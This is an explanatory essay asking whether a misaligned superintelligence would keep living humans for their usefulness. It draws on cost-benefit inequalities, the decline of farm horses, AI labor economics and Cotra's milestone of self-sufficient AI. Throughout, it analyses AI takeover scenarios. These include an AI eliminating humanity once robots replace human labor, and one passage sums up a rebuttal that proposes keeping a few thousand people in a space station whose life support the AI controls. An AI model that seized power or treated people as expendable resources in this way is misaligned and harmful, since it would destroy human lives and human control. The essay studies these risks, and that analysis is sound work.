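# Would a superintelligence have its own uses for living humans?

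## What it would mean for humans to be useful to a superintelligence

A superintelligence is an AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at practically every cognitive task. In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey of the field, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom's older wording, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and note that most writers use informal descriptions like this one. A chess program on a phone already plays far better than any grandmaster. A superintelligence would have a similar lead in engineering, persuasion, military planning and almost everything else people do by thinking.

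An AI is misaligned if it pursues goals that give human welfare little or no weight. For example, a satellite navigation program that considers only travel time will send lorries down a street where children play, because it doesn't take their safety into account. The same indifference could be fatal in a far more capable system. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite arguments by Bostrom and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro that extra resources help with almost any goal, so an AI indifferent to people would still have reason to acquire the land, energy and matter they use.

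Whether such an AI would still keep some people alive because it had a use for them depends on how it valued them. Something has instrumental value if it is a means to another goal, as a bus ticket is a means to a journey. A terminal goal is one an agent pursues for its own sake, as when someone plays the piano alone for pleasure. Most of the proposed uses for humans are instrumental, so the AI would be keeping people for what they helped it achieve, not out of affection for them.

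### Four questions

Four questions apply to any proposed use.

1. Do living humans supply something the AI wants?
2. Would a substitute supply it more cheaply?
3. Does the benefit exceed upkeep plus the risk people pose?
4. How long does that remain true?

The word "living" matters in the first of these, since a library can supply what people have already written, and a freezer can supply their DNA. A substitute is anything that would do for the AI what living humans do, such as a robot, a record, a brain scan or a simulation. The comparison of benefit with cost is a simple inequality:

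*B* > *U* + *R*

*B* is the benefit to the AI of keeping a given group of people, measured by what it would lose if they were gone. This is often much less than the value of their work. Suppose their work is worth *V* to the AI, and a perfect substitute would take resources worth *C*. Without these people, the AI would either use the substitute and lose *C*, or go without and lose *V*. It would choose the smaller loss, so *B* is the smaller of *V* and *C*.

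*U* is upkeep, meaning the land, energy and materials needed to keep those people alive and functioning. It includes the value of whatever else the AI could have done with those resources, so it can rise even if people consume no more than before. An AI that surrounded the sun with solar collectors would have to let some light through to Earth or heat the planet some other way, and *U* would include the energy it lost by doing so.

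*R* is the expected loss from harm people might do, plus the resources spent guarding against it. People might sabotage machinery or build another superintelligence with different goals. The other superintelligence is probably the larger worry, because people will have just shown that they can build one.

Suppose, for illustration, that the work is worth 50 units a year, the substitute costs 10 (*C*), upkeep is 6 (*U*) and risk is 1 (*R*). Then *B* is 10, the right-hand side is 7, and the AI does better by keeping the people. If the cost of the substitute falls to 5, *B* also falls to 5 and the inequality fails, so the reason for keeping them lapses even though the AI wants the work exactly as much as before. Greater capability tends to lower *C* and may raise *U* as the AI finds better uses for land and energy. It might also lower *R*, since a stronger AI has less to fear, and only this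 change favors people.

The inequality leaves out the effort and risk of getting rid of people, which could be high for an AI that is still weak. Such an AI may leave humans alone for reasons that have little to do with their usefulness, and those reasons weaken as it grows stronger.

### Cows, chickens and the efficiency argument

The best-known case against human usefulness comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who have long argued that superintelligence threatens human survival. Their *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution* responds to several hopeful proposals. By their account, the AI pioneer Jürgen Schmidhuber thought that an AI that prefers simplicity would end up loving humans, because humans are good at simplifying. Others expect an AI with aesthetic tastes to keep people around to make art. Yudkowsky and Soares group these proposals with a plan by Elon Musk's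 company xAI to build an AI that cares about truth and curiosity.

Yudkowsky and Soares test the reasoning on a more neutral goal, symmetry. Human bodies have two matching sides and human factories make many car wheels, but an AI that valued symmetry could make something more symmetrical out of a person's atoms, and better factories for symmetrical objects out of an economy's materials. Even if the AI had a peculiar notion of symmetry on which humans scored very well, the people now alive would not be the most symmetrical humans possible, and the AI could do better by cloning the best specimen or engineering new ones. Letting people live freely in their own homes would also not be the most efficient way to store symmetrical humans, so Yudkowsky and Soares expect something closer to a farm.

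Yudkowsky and Soares use cows as their main example of how being kept for one's usefulness ends. People keep cows for milk and meat because nobody can yet make beef cheaply any other way. But raising cattle takes a lot of farmland, and several companies are trying to produce beef without the animal. Yudkowsky and Soares write, "If humanity were better at rearranging atoms, there would be many fewer cows."

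The argument is strong, but it assumes that the AI can turn matter into nearly anything, and easily enough to make switching worthwhile. A mature superintelligence might well be able to do that, but an early one with few robots and no factories of its own could not. Today's cows are evidence for this limit too, since farmers have kept cattle for thousands of years although a better arrangement of the same atoms was always possible in principle. So the argument is mostly about the eventual outcome and is little help in predicting when it would happen.

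It also assumes that the AI can get what it wants without the people who supply it. This is true of symmetry, heat and car wheels. It is less obvious for a response-based goal, which is defined by how people react, such as whether they approve or how long they use a product. The AI might still find a substitute that takes fewer resources than an ordinary human. But the "almost" in the piece's title seems justified, because whether the substitute's reactions count as human responses depends on the goal's exact content, however good the AI is at engineering.

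### The claim that machines will need us

Samuel Butler took the opposite view in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter signed "Cellarius" that a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed in June 1863. He proposed that machines were evolving faster than animals or plants ever had and would in time succeed humans as the dominant form of life. He expected people to be to machines roughly what dogs and horses are to people.

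He thought this might be comfortable, because machines could not eat people as people eat sheep, and they would need human hands to feed them, repair them, turn dead machines into new ones and, above all, produce their young. If Britain lost all its animals and its foreign trade at once, he argued, the loss of human life would be terrible, and machines without people would fare as badly or worse. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (2018), a scholarly account of early ideas of this sort, also attributes the machines' expected kindness to their reliance on human care.

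Butler also saw the limit of this reasoning. He wrote that humans would always make the new machines, but conceded a few lines later that this would hold only "until the reproductive organs of the machines have been developed", and observed that machinery was already helping to make machinery. In present terms, he was describing the arrival of self-sufficient AI, meaning AI systems with enough machines and infrastructure to maintain and expand themselves without human work. The time left before then did not reassure him. His letter ends with a call to destroy every machine, though it is hard to say how far he was joking.

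The other argument that writers have brought into this debate comes from logic. In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed that for any consistent formal system *F* that can handle basic arithmetic, and whose axioms a computer could list, one can construct a sentence *G* that amounts to "*F* does not prove this sentence". If *F* is consistent, it cannot prove *G*, so *G* is true. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that no machine can equal a human mind, because a machine is in effect such a system and a human can see that its *G* is true. The usual reply, which goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, is that the human knows only that if *F* is consistent, then *G* is true. *F* can also prove that conditional statement, and for a complicated system the human has no special way of checking that it is consistent.

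Lucas argued that minds are not machines. His argument would give an AI a reason to keep people alive only if the AI badly wanted to know whether its own Gödel sentence was true and had no other way to find out. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) list Lucas among critics whose objections, even if correct, do not count against the possibility of AI, because a machine can reshape the world to suit its preferences without having every property of a human mind.

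Lucas's argument appeared in the debate in 2012, when Kaj Sotala was drafting a survey later published with Roman Yampolskiy. Sotala had planned a category called "They Will Need Us", for claims that AI poses little danger because it will always want something only humans have. He had two sources for it, found the result thin, and asked online for more. He wanted arguments that killing everyone would destroy something irreplaceable, and he explicitly excluded the familiar argument from trade.

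The replies did not fill the gap. Several readers objected to the sources he already had. One said that an unproved Gödel sentence would hardly make an AI regret killing humanity, and another pictured "truth farms" in which captive people judge such sentences until the machines work out how people do it. A reader who had interviewed the novelist Vernor Vinge passed on his suggestion that humans could serve as a backup if every machine failed. Someone else thought that AIs would study their own origins to learn what aliens might be like. Another pointed out that the outcome would not be good for humans just because an AI needed them.

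Sotala and Yampolskiy's finished survey does not include the planned category about human usefulness among its reasons for inaction. The reasons it discusses are that AI of human-level generality is too far off to worry about, that it carries little risk, and that human extinction would not matter. The closest Sotala and Yampolskiy come to human usefulness is a passage on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at every task, because each can specialize in what it gives up least to produce. They object that this argument assumes the AI lacks the will or the opportunity to eliminate humans and replace them with a better trading partner.

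In 2023 four writers published an open appeal to a future superintelligence, hoping it would end up in training data. They assumed the superintelligence would neither love nor hate people, and offered it more than a dozen reasons for restraint. Many of these are warnings, for example that the AI might be inside a simulation that tests its conduct, or that its makers might have hidden a trap in its code. Such warnings could deter the AI from killing people because of the danger to itself, even if living humans were of no use to it.

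A few of the reasons do describe a use. The writers suggest that people could generate more training data or act as ambassadors to alien species. Their opening argument is from option value, the value of postponing an irreversible act while there may be more to learn. An AI that expects to learn a great deal might later discover a need for humans, and recreating them would probably take more resources than keeping them. As a fallback, the writers ask that an AI determined to kill everyone first make sure it can bring people back. This considerably weakens the argument for keeping people alive, because an AI able to rebuild humans from stored records would have the same option with nobody alive. One reader, answering in the role of the AI, added that a sufficiently capable system would eventually work out whether it had any use for people.

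### How many people, and in what condition

A rebuttal to the appeal appeared soon afterwards, written largely from the AI's side and with some relish. It accepted that several of the reasons were valid but denied that they protected many people. It argued that a few thousand humans would be enough to hedge against some future need, just as conserving the three-toed sloth does not require a billion sloths. It proposed housing these humans in a space station, where the AI could switch off the life support if they caused trouble. It also suggested that research into dreams or conscious experience might need only living brains, without the rest of the body.

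He did not calculate the figure of a few thousand, and the appeal gives no calculation to support its claim that recreating humanity would take more resources than preserving it. The point about numbers still holds. Four thousand people would be one in two million of those now alive. In the inequality, *B* usually grows quickly with the first people kept and then levels off, because the ten-thousandth specimen or ambassador adds almost nothing. *U* keeps growing with every extra person, and *R* very likely does too. Labor is the main exception, since an AI that ran the world's mines and power stations with human workers would need many of them. The appeal also stresses that sparing humanity would take few resources, but this is a better argument for keeping the first few thousand people than for keeping the remaining eight billion.

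Even those few thousand might not live well. Butler expected good treatment because he thought people treated their horses, dogs, cattle and sheep with great kindness. He even claimed that eating meat had added to the happiness of animals. Yudkowsky and Soares point instead to modern egg farms, whose managers need living hens but keep them in miserable conditions because that is the cheapest way to get eggs. Breeders have also given some meat chickens breasts so large that the birds cannot walk. Any pressure for better treatment comes from people who care about chickens for the chickens' sake.

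Humans might need a certain amount of well-being to be useful. A technician who is starving or in despair will make mistakes, and a study of normal human behavior needs people who are behaving normally. But the AI would supply food, company or freedom only until more of it stopped improving the results, and it would have the same reason to look for a way to get those results with fewer resources.

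## Working horses and the market value of human labor

Labor could keep more people alive than any other use, because an AI that ran its economy on human work might want billions of workers. Whether it would want them depends on what human work is worth once machines can do all of it. Writers on this question usually begin with the example of working horses.

### From 26 million to 3 million

Kilby (2007), in *The Demographics of the U.S. Equine Population*, gives these totals for horses and mules in the United States:

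| Year | Horses and mules (millions) |
|---|---|
| 1900 | 21.5 |
| 1915 | 26.5 |
| 1930 | 18.9 |
| 1940 | 13.9 |
| 1950 | 7.6 |
| 1960 | 3.1 |

The number of horses and mules on US farms fell 88 percent from 1915 to 1960, and the decline sped up over time. Csorba (1959), in *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*, a report for the US Department of Agriculture, gives declines of 44 percent between 1920 and 1940, 46 percent between 1940 and 1950, and 57 percent between 1950 and 1958, or roughly 3, 6, and 10 percent a year.

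The decline of working horses was hard to foresee in 1900, because machines had so far made more work for them. An online essay, *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, describes how the railway cut the number of coaches between Liverpool and Manchester from twenty-nine a day in early 1830 to one in 1833. But passengers and freight still had to get to and from the stations, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

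Tractors first took over the heaviest jobs, which required several animals harnessed together. By 1956, Csorba reports, farmers used horses and mules mainly for light work such as planting and cultivating, and two-thirds of the farms that still worked them did so on fewer than ten days a year. Working animals lasted longest on small cotton and tobacco farms in the South, because a farmer with a few acres couldn't afford to buy a tractor and its implements for so little work. These farms kept mules even though tractors could be cheaper to run. A Southern study from 1943 had found that tractors cut operating costs per acre by up to half for some operations.

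Cheaper feed didn't save working horses either. According to the essay on horse employment, the price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930. The essay suggests that the other costs of keeping a horse mattered more. A horse needs shelter, veterinary care and a good deal of the farmer's time, and tractors made none of these cheaper.

At first the numbers fell mostly without slaughter. Many farmers kept their old animals after buying a tractor, partly out of attachment, and presumably didn't breed replacements. In 1940 the inspected slaughterhouses killed animals equal to 6 percent of that year's decline. By 1956 the figure was 49 percent, and most of the meat went into dog and cat food.

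Horse numbers later recovered as people kept horses for riding, sport and company. Kilby places the low point in the 1950s and reports an estimate of 9.2 million for 2003 from the American Horse Council, a lobbying group. The Department of Agriculture counted only 3.75 million horses, mules and donkeys in 2002, but its census covers only farms that produce at least $1,000 worth of goods a year, so it misses a family with two ponies. Kilby gets close to the Horse Council's number by adding an estimate of companion horses to the farm count. The 1960 figure may miss riding horses for the same reason, and if so, the population less than tripled. Census results in the trade magazine Stable Management show 3.6 million horses and ponies on farms in 2002, 4.0 million in 2007 and 3.6 million in 2012.

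The recovery in horse numbers is poor evidence that a superintelligence would keep people. Horses came back because rich humans enjoy them, and an AI indifferent to people would have no similar reason to keep them.

### Leontief's comparison

Wassily Leontief, a Nobel laureate in economics, was comparing workers with horses by 1966. In *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (Leontief, 1979), he used horses to show a flaw in how economists measure labor productivity, which is output divided by the number of workers. If a constant harvest is divided by fewer and fewer farm horses, their "productivity" rises every year, even though they were becoming a steadily worse buy compared with tractors. He had the same worry about telephone operators, whose measured productivity would become infinite when the last one lost her job. High output per worker therefore doesn't show that the remaining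 workers' jobs are safe.

In the same article, Leontief wrote that "human beings are not horses", because people can think for themselves and, in a democracy, vote. He hoped they would vote for shorter working hours and policies to support family incomes. His later statements were bleaker. In 1982 he wrote that human labor had always been the principal factor of production but might not remain so (reprinted in Conversable Economist, 2016). In *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment*, Leontief (1983) expected the role of human labor to shrink in the same way as the role of farm horses, which had shrunk until it disappeared.

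Most economists now think this prediction failed, with some justification. American unemployment passed 10 percent in 1982 and has generally stayed far below that since. But horses also remained useful through several generations of machines that could each do only part of their work, until the tractor could do nearly all of it. The computers of 1982 were more like the railway, which had replaced horses for only some tasks. People, unlike horses, can vote, but voting protects them only while elected governments control the machines, and a misaligned superintelligence would have no reason to respect the result.

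### A task, but not a living

The standard reply to Leontief is that, because of comparative advantage, even the less productive party has something worth trading. Suppose one AI unit, meaning a fixed amount of hardware with its software, can make either 100 designs or 1,000 meals a day. A person can make either one design every ten days or 10 meals a day.

| | Designs per day | Meals per day | Designs given up for each meal |
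|---|---|---|---|
| AI unit | 100 | 1,000 | 0.1 |
| Person | 0.1 | 10 | 0.01 |

The AI unit is a thousand times better than the person at design and a hundred times better at cooking. But it gives up a tenth of a design for every meal it cooks, while the person gives up only a hundredth. If both meals and designs are wanted, the person should cook. Unless two producers have exactly the same ratio between their abilities, each can make something by giving up less than the other would. In this sense, there is always a task for humans.

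The AI unit would have needed a hundredth of a day to make the person's ten meals, and it can make one design in that time. So a day of human work is worth one design.

Now suppose that the land, energy and materials that keep the person alive could instead run one-fiftieth of an AI unit, which would produce two designs a day. In the notation of the previous section, *B* is 1 and *U* is 2, so the AI loses one design every day it keeps the person, even though the person still has a comparative advantage in cooking. The AI could use half of the extra capacity to cook the ten meals itself and the other half to produce one more design a day.

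The person frees a hundredth of an AI unit but uses resources that could run a fiftieth of one. An AI that was better at design wouldn't help the person, because the value of the meals and the upkeep would rise in the same proportion. If it learned to make 200 designs a day, the meals would be worth two designs and the upkeep four. The meals would be worth more than the upkeep if new kitchen tools raised the person's output above 20 meals a day. The person would fall further short if the AI learned to cook faster or needed less energy to run.

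Even a person who passed this test could be sure only of being worth keeping, not of being fed, because the theory of trade assumes, but does not show, that the stronger party will pay for the meals rather than take them.

### When chips are the bottleneck

The example assumes that the AI can turn food and farmland into more AI. The economics writer Noah Smith thinks this may be hard, and he bases his optimism on it in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, published in his newsletter Noahpinion. He accepts that AI may become better than people at every task. But AI needs computing power (compute), which human brains and muscles don't use. Compute therefore limits only AI, much as the hours in a day limit a busy executive who types faster than her secretary.

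Smith illustrates this with a doctor's appointment. A certain amount of compute could provide $1,000 worth of medical care in an hour, while a human doctor could provide $200 worth. But the same compute could provide $2,000 worth of electrical engineering in that hour, so using it for the appointment would lose $1,000 on balance. The AI should do the engineering and leave the patient to the human doctor. He adds that no amount of computing power would change this, because a richer society would find ever more valuable uses for it.

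Applied to the cooking example, Smith's case is that the AI has plenty of energy but is short of chips, so the resources for a person's upkeep can't be used to run any AI. *U* is then close to zero designs, and a cook whose meals are worth one design is worth keeping.

Smith acknowledges a case in which this argument fails. Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, he writes, but they also took up urban land for stables and the time of the people who looked after them, and both had better uses once motor vehicles arrived. Humans could lose out in a similar way over energy. If energy were the only constraint on compute, the owners of AI could bid up its price until ordinary people couldn't afford fuel or food. Smith expects governments to prevent this by taxing AI or limiting the resources it uses. In a recent preface, he presents the piece as an argument for some legal limit on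 data centers.

*I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, from the newsletter Am I Stronger Yet, objects that Smith has by this point stopped making an economic argument. His principle was supposed to secure work for people, but he ends up relying on a belief that voters wouldn't let each other starve. A superintelligence that had displaced the voters' governments wouldn't be restrained in that way. The newsletter also notes that most jobs use up something valuable besides the worker's time. A human cook uses ingredients and a kitchen, and if the AI could make better meals with them, part of what the cook seems to contribute is the value of the ingredients.

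It is unclear how long chips will stay the bottleneck. Smith cites Rock's law, by which the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years, as a sign that turning energy into compute is hard. But AI is also getting more out of each chip. A September 2026 report listed on Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* page estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. If the same happened with kitchen work, a person who frees a hundredth of an AI unit this year would free less than a thousandth next year. But the estimate comes from tests in mathematics, science and games of skill, and similar gains in physical work may come much later.

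Smith also assumes that there will always be a better use for compute. *The Economics of Superabundant AI* (Garicano, 2025) models what happens if there isn't. In the model, a solved problem is worth 1, an AI working alone solves a fraction *z* of the problems it attempts, and turning a messy need into a problem the AI can attempt costs *C*. If *C* is less than *z*, entrepreneurs prepare new problems until they have used all the spare compute. The price of compute then settles at *z* − *C*, and people whose work saves compute earn something. If *C* is at least *z*, nobody prepares new problems, some compute sits idle and its price drops to zero. Workers who know less than the AI then lose their jobs, provided the AI can operate without a human in the loop.

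Garicano concludes that humans would end up like working horses only if AI is autonomous, there is more compute than useful work for it, and new work is too expensive to prepare. This is too reassuring here, because none of his workers has to earn more than the resources they consume are worth. An AI with an open-ended goal would probably never run out of uses for compute, so human work would always save it some, but the farmland that feeds people could save it more if put to other uses.

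### Wages below subsistence

Matthew Barnett looks at the long run in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, an essay from January 2025. AGI, short for artificial general intelligence, here means technology that can stand in for human workers in every task. He starts from a standard formula for an economy's output:

*Y* = *A* *L*ᵃ *K*ᵇ *W*ᶜ

*L* is labor, *K* is capital such as factories and roads, *W* is land or any other resource that nobody can make more of, and *A* is the level of technology. The exponents are positive and add up to 1. In a competitive market the wage equals the extra output from one more worker:

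wage = *a* *A* *L*ᵃ⁻¹ *K*ᵇ *W*ᶜ

Since AGI can do any job, every AGI adds to *L*. The exponent on *L* in the second formula is negative, so more workers, human or AGI, mean a lower wage. Extra capital raises the wage again, and could restore it fully if capital and labor were the only inputs. But because land is fixed, when labor and capital both grow by some factor, the wage changes by that factor to the power −*c*. For example, if *c* is 0.1 and both grow a thousandfold, the wage halves, and technology has to double to bring it back to where it started.

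Barnett thinks technology might well grow faster than that for many years, because AGIs would do research too, but he doubts it can do so forever. Productivity growth of only 1 percent a year would multiply output per unit of input by about 10¹²⁹ over 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, he expects a return to the conditions before the Industrial Revolution, when population growth kept wages near subsistence.

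In those days wages had a floor, because if they fell too low, people died, labor became scarce and wages recovered. With AGI, the floor is the cost of running another AGI, which he expects to be lower than the cost of feeding a human who does the same work. Land now used to grow food could be used for computers instead. He puts the chance that human wages fall below subsistence at about 1 in 3 within 20 years and 2 in 3 within 100.

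He calls the numbers guesses, and they are too low for a world run by a misaligned AI. He allows for laws that protect human workers and for customers who prefer to deal with a person, and both would probably disappear along with human control.

### The price of a replacement

In *We Won't be Missed*, the economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) derives a definite price for human work. He assumes that a finite amount of compute can do any kind of work that people do, and that the total supply of compute keeps growing. He separates bottleneck work, such as producing energy or advancing science, from supplementary work, which does not need to expand for the economy to keep growing. His examples of supplementary work include crafts, hospitality and, with some humor, academic economics.

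In his model, AI eventually takes part in all bottleneck work. This looks like a violation of comparative advantage, which seems to call for humans and machines to specialize in different things. Suppose they did, with humans doing all the farming and machines everything else. The machines' output would keep growing and the farmers' would not, so food would become the limit on the whole economy. It would then pay to move some compute into farming. Once compute does part of every essential job, a worker in any of them is worth the compute that they save:

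wage = price of a unit of compute × units of compute needed to do the same work

If AI would need 5 units of compute at $40 each to do a day of someone's work, that person's daily wage is $200. People in supplementary jobs that AI doesn't do earn less than their replacement cost, since otherwise AI would do those jobs too. Replacement cost is therefore also a ceiling on wages, which matches the previous section's rule that *B* can't exceed the cost of a substitute.

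Wages stay positive in this model but become a negligible part of the economy. Restrepo uses estimates of up to 10¹⁸ operations a second for a human brain and up to 10⁵⁴ for all the computers an economy might eventually have. Eight billion brains would then provide less than one part in 10²⁶ of the total computing power. Even this may overstate the human share, because the value of labor depends on the compute needed to do the job, and a machine can often do the job without imitating a brain, as a pocket calculator does when it adds up a clerk's sums.

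Restrepo also proves a more encouraging result, that workers as a group earn at least as much as they did before AGI. If a small group of them moved into a zone without AGI, they would produce what they used to produce. In an economy that is already efficient, the move can't raise total output, so they must have been producing at least that much outside. But the proof requires compute and human skill to be the only scarce resources. Otherwise, as Restrepo says, the workers in the zone would have to compete with the AI economy for whatever else was scarce, such as land. He and Barnett disagree on this point. Restrepo expects AGI to expand the supply of land and energy too, and he points out that people own these resources and would collect any increase in their value.

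In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, a podcast episode about Restrepo's paper, Benzell and Fradkin suggest reading the paper as a formal version of the hope that an AGI would keep people around to trade with. The paper does show that human work would be worth something. However, Restrepo takes the workers' existence as given and doesn't consider what else could be done with their food. An AI that owned the land would consider this, and would see the no-AGI zone as good land earning a poor return.

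His result also affects how many workers would be worth keeping. Once output is just a sum of compute and human work measured in compute, the billionth worker with a given skill saves as much compute as the first. Either none of these workers are worth their upkeep, or nearly all of them are, up to the point where upkeep gets more expensive. Supplementary work is different, because a few cooks or judges could be worth keeping when a million are not.

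### Are humans different from horses?

Several economists think the comparison with horses fails. Tabarrok (2025), in *What About The Horses?*, gives three main reasons, and each looks different if the AI, rather than people, owns the capital.

The first is that AI is an imperfect substitute for people. Two kinds of worker are perfect substitutes if one can replace the other at the same rate in every job. If an AI is worth 1,000 software engineers but only two economists, it isn't a perfect substitute, and people can specialize where its lead is smallest. Tabarrok claims that engines, by contrast, were about a hundred times better than horses at everything.

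The farm records don't support him. Csorba's figures show that tractors were far better at heavy work long before they took over planting. As late as 1940, most American farms had horses or mules and no tractor. Horses and tractors were imperfect substitutes for decades, which slowed the horses' decline but didn't prevent it. Tabarrok is probably right that AI and people differ more than tractors and horses did, and this will remain true whoever owns the AI. But that difference only gives people a comparative advantage, and the cook in the example had a large one.

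His second reason is that people can use new tools. Farmers still make money although food is cheap, because a farmer can drive a tractor and a horse can't. The author of the essay on horse employment tests this with a small model in a comment below it:

output = *H* × *L*^(2/3) × *K*₁^(1/3) + *M* × *K*₂

The first term is production by people with equipment, and the second is production by machines alone. *H* and *M* are the quality of the technology in each, and the owner divides the capital between *K*₁ and *K*₂ to get the most output. As *M* improves, the owner gets more output by moving equipment from people to full automation. With these exponents (the one-third is a conventional value), wages hold steady only if *H* improves at least a third as fast as *M*. If full automation improved by 10 percent a year, the technology that people work with would need to improve by more than 3 percent.

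Steady wages wouldn't be enough to make people worth keeping to an AI that owned everything. If the AI could invest a person's upkeep in its own machines, the value of that upkeep would grow as fast as *M*. *H* would then have to improve as fast as *M* for people to remain worth keeping, which is three times as demanding as keeping wages steady. People could still use tools under an AI owner, but the AI would decide which tools to develop and who got to use them.

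Tabarrok's third reason is that people will own the AIs and spend the proceeds on things that people make. Brian Albrecht has developed this idea furthest, in a working paper that he summarizes in an essay. Albrecht (2026) points out in *You are not a horse* that the demand for labor would disappear only if none of the money anyone spent went to workers anywhere in the supply chain. When AI makes one thing cheaper, customers have money left over for something else. In the past they have spent much of it on services, where more of each dollar goes to workers.

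Albrecht gives a deliberately pessimistic example in which 85 percent of spending goes to things made with no human labor, and labor makes up at least 30 percent of the value of the rest. Workers then receive at least 4.5 percent of all spending (0.15 × 0.30). Both percentages are assumptions, and the economist Philip Trammell has argued that the human part could keep shrinking as AI invents new products. He compares it to the original Coca-Cola, which once had half of the soda market and fell below 20 percent as other drinks multiplied. Albrecht replies that some taste for human work seems durable. In one set of experiments, knowing that nobody else could buy an identical piece raised the value of human-made art by 44 percent and of AI-made art by only 21 percent.

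This is decent evidence about what people buy, but it is no use if people have no money. *Life after work* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) is more radically optimistic, predicting that wages will collapse and most people will live better than ever on income from investments and other sources. That prediction also fails if people have no money. Smith worries that AI might one day demand ownership of its own means of production, and says his whole argument assumes it won't. If it did, the AI would be the only customer with much to spend. It would have no use for a waiter's company or a hand-thrown pot unless its own goals required something human. For ordinary work, it would compare a person's output with what the same land and energy could produce without that person.

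## How long AI would need human hands

Comparing a cook's output with the cook's upkeep makes sense only if a machine could do the cooking. Much of the work that keeps AI running still requires people, who maintain the power stations, repair the chip-making equipment and dig the ore. In the inequality *B* > *U* + *R*, the cost of a substitute (*C*) for this work is so high that *B* equals *V*, which here is the value to the AI of continuing to run at all. How long this lasts depends mostly on how soon robots can do the work.

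### From the mine to the data center

Globaia's online atlas of AI's physical supply chain lists 109 stages, from raw materials to finished AI services, and 213 dependencies between them. At 32 of these stages, one company, country or site controls most of the world's supply. If everyone died tomorrow, some stages would matter to an AI much sooner than others.

Electricity would probably run out first. Without people to deliver fuel and mend lines, much of the grid might fail within days, and an AI without power couldn't plan a repair. Data centers would fail next, since pumps leak and cooling units break down. The Washington think tank CSIS, in *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge*, points out that nobody can wire, cool or commission a data center without electricians, pipefitters, welders, laborers and air-conditioning technicians. *Counting Atoms*, an essay on the industry behind AI,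 adds that every transformer needs a team to install and connect it, every gas turbine needs specialist welders for its hottest pipes, and every liquid cooling loop needs technicians to plumb and pressure-test it. It cites an American Welding Society estimate that the United States will be short of 427,000 welders by 2028.

Most of this evidence is about building new capacity. Running a finished data center takes far fewer people than building one, so an AI that stayed the same size would need fewer people than one that grew.

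Chips would last longer than the power supply. An AI cut off from new chips could keep using its old ones, probably for years, as they gradually failed. But chips are hard to replace. *Counting Atoms* estimates that a new chip factory costs $15 billion to $20 billion and takes three to four years to build and bring up to speed. The most advanced factories print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, using machines from the Dutch company ASML. Two German companies, Carl Zeiss SMT and Trumpf, make parts for these machines that nobody else can make, according to *The Machine Behind AI*, an online analysis of the supply chain.

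The blogger dnhkng, in *The Silicon Leash*, concludes that a superintelligence couldn't end this dependence through better design, so neither it nor humanity could safely turn on the other. Part of the argument is that if AI put most people out of work, consumers would stop buying, investment would dry up and the chip industry would collapse. That would be a serious problem for an AI that had to buy its chips, but much less of one for an AI that could order factories to stay open. And the ultraviolet machines are necessary only for the most advanced chips, so an AI that used older designs would keep running, though it would grow more slowly.

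Mines are the slowest part of the supply chain to build. New copper deposits take 10 to 15 years to develop, according to *Counting Atoms*. But an AI that inherited all of humanity's wiring wouldn't run short of copper for some time.

### Cotra's milestone and Lee's doubts

In *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, proposed a milestone she calls a self-sufficient AI population. This population includes AI systems and the chips, power plants, factories and robots that support them. It counts as self-sufficient if "the AIs could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely" even if every human suddenly died.

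To meet this standard, the AIs would have to repair and eventually replace everything they run on. At first they could multiply by making their software more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same hardware. After that they would need robots to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build new data centers and power stations. Cotra adds that over longer periods they would have to find new materials as the old ones ran out, cope with their own pollution and protect themselves against geomagnetic storms.

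Self-sufficiency also depends on what people have let the AI run. An AI might be clever enough to operate every power plant, but if humans still did that work, their sudden deaths could leave the AI without electricity before it had built robots to take over. Cotra expects the gap between what AI can do and what it is used for to last no more than a couple of years, because the companies involved are eager to automate and face little regulation.

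She chose the milestone partly because AIs that killed everyone before they were self-sufficient would destroy themselves too. They could still seize power earlier, and she thinks they might control the world while depending on people for important physical tasks.

An AI could probably do without people somewhat before it met the full definition. It would need only enough robots, spare parts and know-how to build whatever its supply chain still lacked before its existing equipment wore out. For example, if its chips would last six years and its robots could build a working chip factory in four, it could survive losing everyone who worked in the old factories.

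Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI might arrive within five years and is more likely than not to arrive within ten, by early 2036. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a discussion with Cotra in the magazine Asterisk, Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, gives it less than a 10 percent chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10 to 20 percent.

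His main reason is experience. Six years before the discussion, he went to see the sidewalk robots that the company Starship was using to deliver lunches at George Mason University. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to spread everywhere. Starship is now much bigger, but its robots are still not everywhere. He can't say exactly why, but he thinks maintenance and thin profit margins probably contributed. Self-driving cars followed a similar course. Ten years ago, Waymo's software handled about 99 percent of situations correctly, and nobody could predict how long the rest would take.

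Lee's examples are good evidence against expecting a quick rollout once a demonstration works. But human engineers did the slow work in both cases, so the examples are weaker evidence about a world that already contains a superintelligence. Cotra's forecast relies on AI becoming much better at that sort of engineering, and Lee himself wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary mental abilities within ten years.

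### Bodies or brains

Cotra and Lee agree that current humanoid robots aren't very useful, but they disagree about why. Cotra suspects the main limit is the robots' control software, as she thinks it was for self-driving cars. If so, a better AI could make existing robots useful very quickly. Lee blames the robots' bodies, pointing out that dancing is fairly easy for a robot because it is mostly physics, while picking up something fragile takes exactly the right amount of force. Human hands do this with many touch sensors and very fine control.

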